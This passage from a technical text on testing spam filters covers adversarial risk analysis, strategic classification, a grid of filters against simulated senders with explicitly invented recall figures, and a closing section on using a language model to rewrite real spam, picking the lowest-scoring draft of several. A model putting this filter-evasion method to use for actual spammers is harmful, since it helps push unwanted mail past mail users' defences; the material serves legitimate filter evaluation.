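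If the defender instead considers all transformation costs from 0 to 16 equally likely, the sender rewrites in only 18.75% of draws, and the ordinary filter becomes the better choice. The method does not need an equilibrium, but its results depend heavily on the defender's beliefs about the sender. Modelling those beliefs can also lead to an endless regress, because the defender may want to model what the sender thinks about the defender's view of the sender. In practice, the analyst has to stop at some level and assign a distribution directly.

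Rios Insua and colleagues simulated a good-word attack on a filter that had no defence, so their result doesn't show how much adversarial risk analysis would help. The false-positive rate they report for the filter, 0.680, is probably a misprint. About 39% of Spambase is spam, so the filter's accuracy of 0.886 before the attack, with 19% of spam missed, implies a rate between 0.06 and 0.07.

Steps 1 to 4 are a convenient way to generate a mixed population for a semi-artificial test. The tester can draw a different ρᵢ, set of word prices and belief about the filter for each campaign. Someone other than the filter's designer should choose the distributions, so that the test does not become circular.

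### Is exact best response a fragile assumption?

Strategic classification studies people who change their features to get a better decision from a classifier, such as loan applicants who try to raise their credit scores. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) counts the Stackelberg game of Brückner and Scheffer as an early example. Jagadeesan and colleagues argue that the field's standard assumption, that people are fully informed and choose an exact best response, leads to fragile conclusions.

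In the standard model, a person receives a fixed reward for a favourable decision, and any change they make reduces their payoff. People below the threshold who would gain overall by reaching it move exactly to it, and everybody else stays put. The scores should therefore pile up at the threshold, with an empty region just below it.

Jagadeesan and colleagues find no such pattern in American credit scores from 2003, when lenders commonly used a cut-off of 620, or in Yelp restaurant ratings, which the site rounds to the nearest half star. The pattern did appear in New York's high school exit exams while teachers could adjust their own students' scores, but it disappeared after grading reforms in 2012. Exact best response thus seems to require the kind of full knowledge of the rule and precise control over the result that these teachers had, and spammers usually have neither.

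The outcome of retraining also depends on everybody behaving as assumed. In a model with one feature, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that if everybody adapts, there is a threshold that retraining leaves unchanged, but no such threshold exists if even a tiny random share of people never adapts. When the threshold is stricter than it would be without adaptation, the otherwise empty region just below it contains only people who don't adapt, and the classifier can reduce its errors on them by lowering the threshold. The others then move to the new threshold, and retraining raises it again. In a simulation with 100,000 people, the threshold swung widely even when almost everybody adapted.

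This objection mostly doesn't apply to the equilibrium sender of 2012, because that sender doesn't receive a fixed reward for getting through. Its logistic loss falls smoothly with the score, so it changes every email a little and no empty region appears. Adding passive senders to that game doesn't destroy its equilibrium, since they are senders with an infinite ρᵢ. But the smooth loss is a mathematical convenience, and a real spammer is paid only for mail that arrives. The problem can return if the tester switches to a sender with a fixed reward or one that changes whole words.

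#### Why a cautious provider may still want it

Under mild conditions, assuming exact best response leads to the strictest optimal threshold of any model in which nobody spends more than the reward is worth and nobody does worse when the threshold is lowered. Jagadeesan and colleagues consider this a defect because a strict threshold forces deserving applicants to spend more to get accepted. They argue that a decision-maker should not pick the plausible model that burdens those applicants most.

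Even if real spammers do not optimise, a mail provider can use a simulated spammer that does to find a filter's worst-case recall. Suppose a spammer earns at most a fixed amount from each delivered email and never spends more than that on altering it. The spammer can get an email past a given filter only if some version that passes costs no more than that amount. An exact best responder sends such a version whenever one exists, so no other spammer with the same costs and limit can get more spam through and push the filter's recall lower.

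This guarantee requires the provider to know the costs and the reward, or to assume low enough costs and a high enough reward. It covers only missed spam, not the burden on legitimate senders, few of whom rewrite their mail to suit a filter. A provider can limit that burden by comparing filters at a fixed false-positive rate, as recommended earlier. Exact best response is then a useful pessimistic case for testing, even if it describes hardly any real spammer.

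### A grid of filters and senders

Different senders can produce different rankings of the filters, so a tester should score every filter against several senders, each at several strengths. The scores form a grid with filters as rows and senders as columns. The filters should include the ordinary classifier, a more heavily regularised version of it, the Nash model, and a filter with evenly distributed weights, such as Invar-SVM.

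| Sender | What it does | How to vary its strength |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Leaves the emails unchanged | Only one version |
| Fixed word edits | Makes changes that the tester chose without looking at the filter | 1, 5 or 20 edits per email |
| Noisy | Responds to a distorted copy of the deployed filter, or chooses from a list by the noisy rule | Noise in the weights, or λ |
| Equilibrium | Responds to the Nash filter computed from its own sample | ρ₊₁ from 2 to 32 |
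| Best response | Responds to the deployed filter's exact weights | ρ₊₁ from 2 to 32 |

The tester should mark every cell in which the filter was built for that sender or tuned on it, because a good score there is weak evidence of how the filter will handle senders it wasn't prepared for. Choosing the most important comparisons before running the test also helps, because with four filters and a dozen or more versions of the senders, some differences will look impressive by chance.

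In the invented results below, each number is a filter's recall at the same false-positive rate, with one strength per sender.

| Filter | Passive | Fixed edits | Noisy | Equilibrium | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Nash model | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Even weights | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

If all five senders are equally common, the Nash model has the highest average, at 0.86, compared with 0.84 for the filter with even weights and 0.82 for the ordinary one. But the ordinary filter has the highest average if passive senders account for more than 60% of the spam and the other four share the rest equally.

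Such a weighted average of recall scores equals the filter's recall on a mixed population, as long as the weights are shares of the spam. The tester can therefore evaluate any mixture without another run. F-measure scores can't be averaged this way.

The filter with even weights does best in the worst case, with a lowest score of 0.78. This criterion depends heavily on the strongest sender in the grid. If the tester adds a sender who may replace every word, all filters fail and the comparison becomes meaningless. A sensible upper limit on word replacement is the point at which readers can no longer tell what the altered messages advertise.

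The Nash model has the lowest maximum regret, at 0.04, compared with 0.07 for the filter with even weights and 0.12 for the ordinary filter. But regret depends on which filters are in the grid, so adding or removing one can change the ranking of the others. The tester should publish the full grid along with the three summaries, so that a provider with different beliefs about its senders can recalculate them.

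#### A language model as one more sender

None of the senders in the grid writes an email that a person would read. A language model can write one by rewriting real spam under instructions to keep the offer, the price and the link. The tester can run two versions of this sender. The first rewrites each message once, without any information about the filter. The second writes several drafts of each message and sends the one with the lowest spam score. The first version measures the harm from fluent rewriting, and the difference between the two measures the harm from responding to the filter.

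The simulated sender gets stronger as k, the number of rewritten versions, grows. If the versions' scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 4 is about 1.0 standard deviation below the average, the best of 16 about 1.8 and the best of 64 about 2.3, so each fourfold increase in k lowers the best score by less than the one before. To simulate a less careful spammer, the tester can apply the noisy rule to the same list of versions, which also gives the rule realistic moves to choose from.

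If a language model has rewritten only the spam in a training set, a filter may learn to block the model's style, and it would then also block legitimate mail that people wrote with the same model. The tester should therefore have the model rewrite some of the legitimate mail too, and measure false positives on those messages separately.

Some models will refuse to rewrite some of the spam. Dropping those messages would leave a sample of unusually harmless advertisements, so the tester should keep them in their original form and report how many there were. The tester should also report the model's name and version, the instructions and the number of rewrites per message, since a newer model may be a stronger sender. All versions of a message should stay in the same sample and count as one campaign in the statistics, because a thousand rewrites of ten advertisements contain only ten offers.
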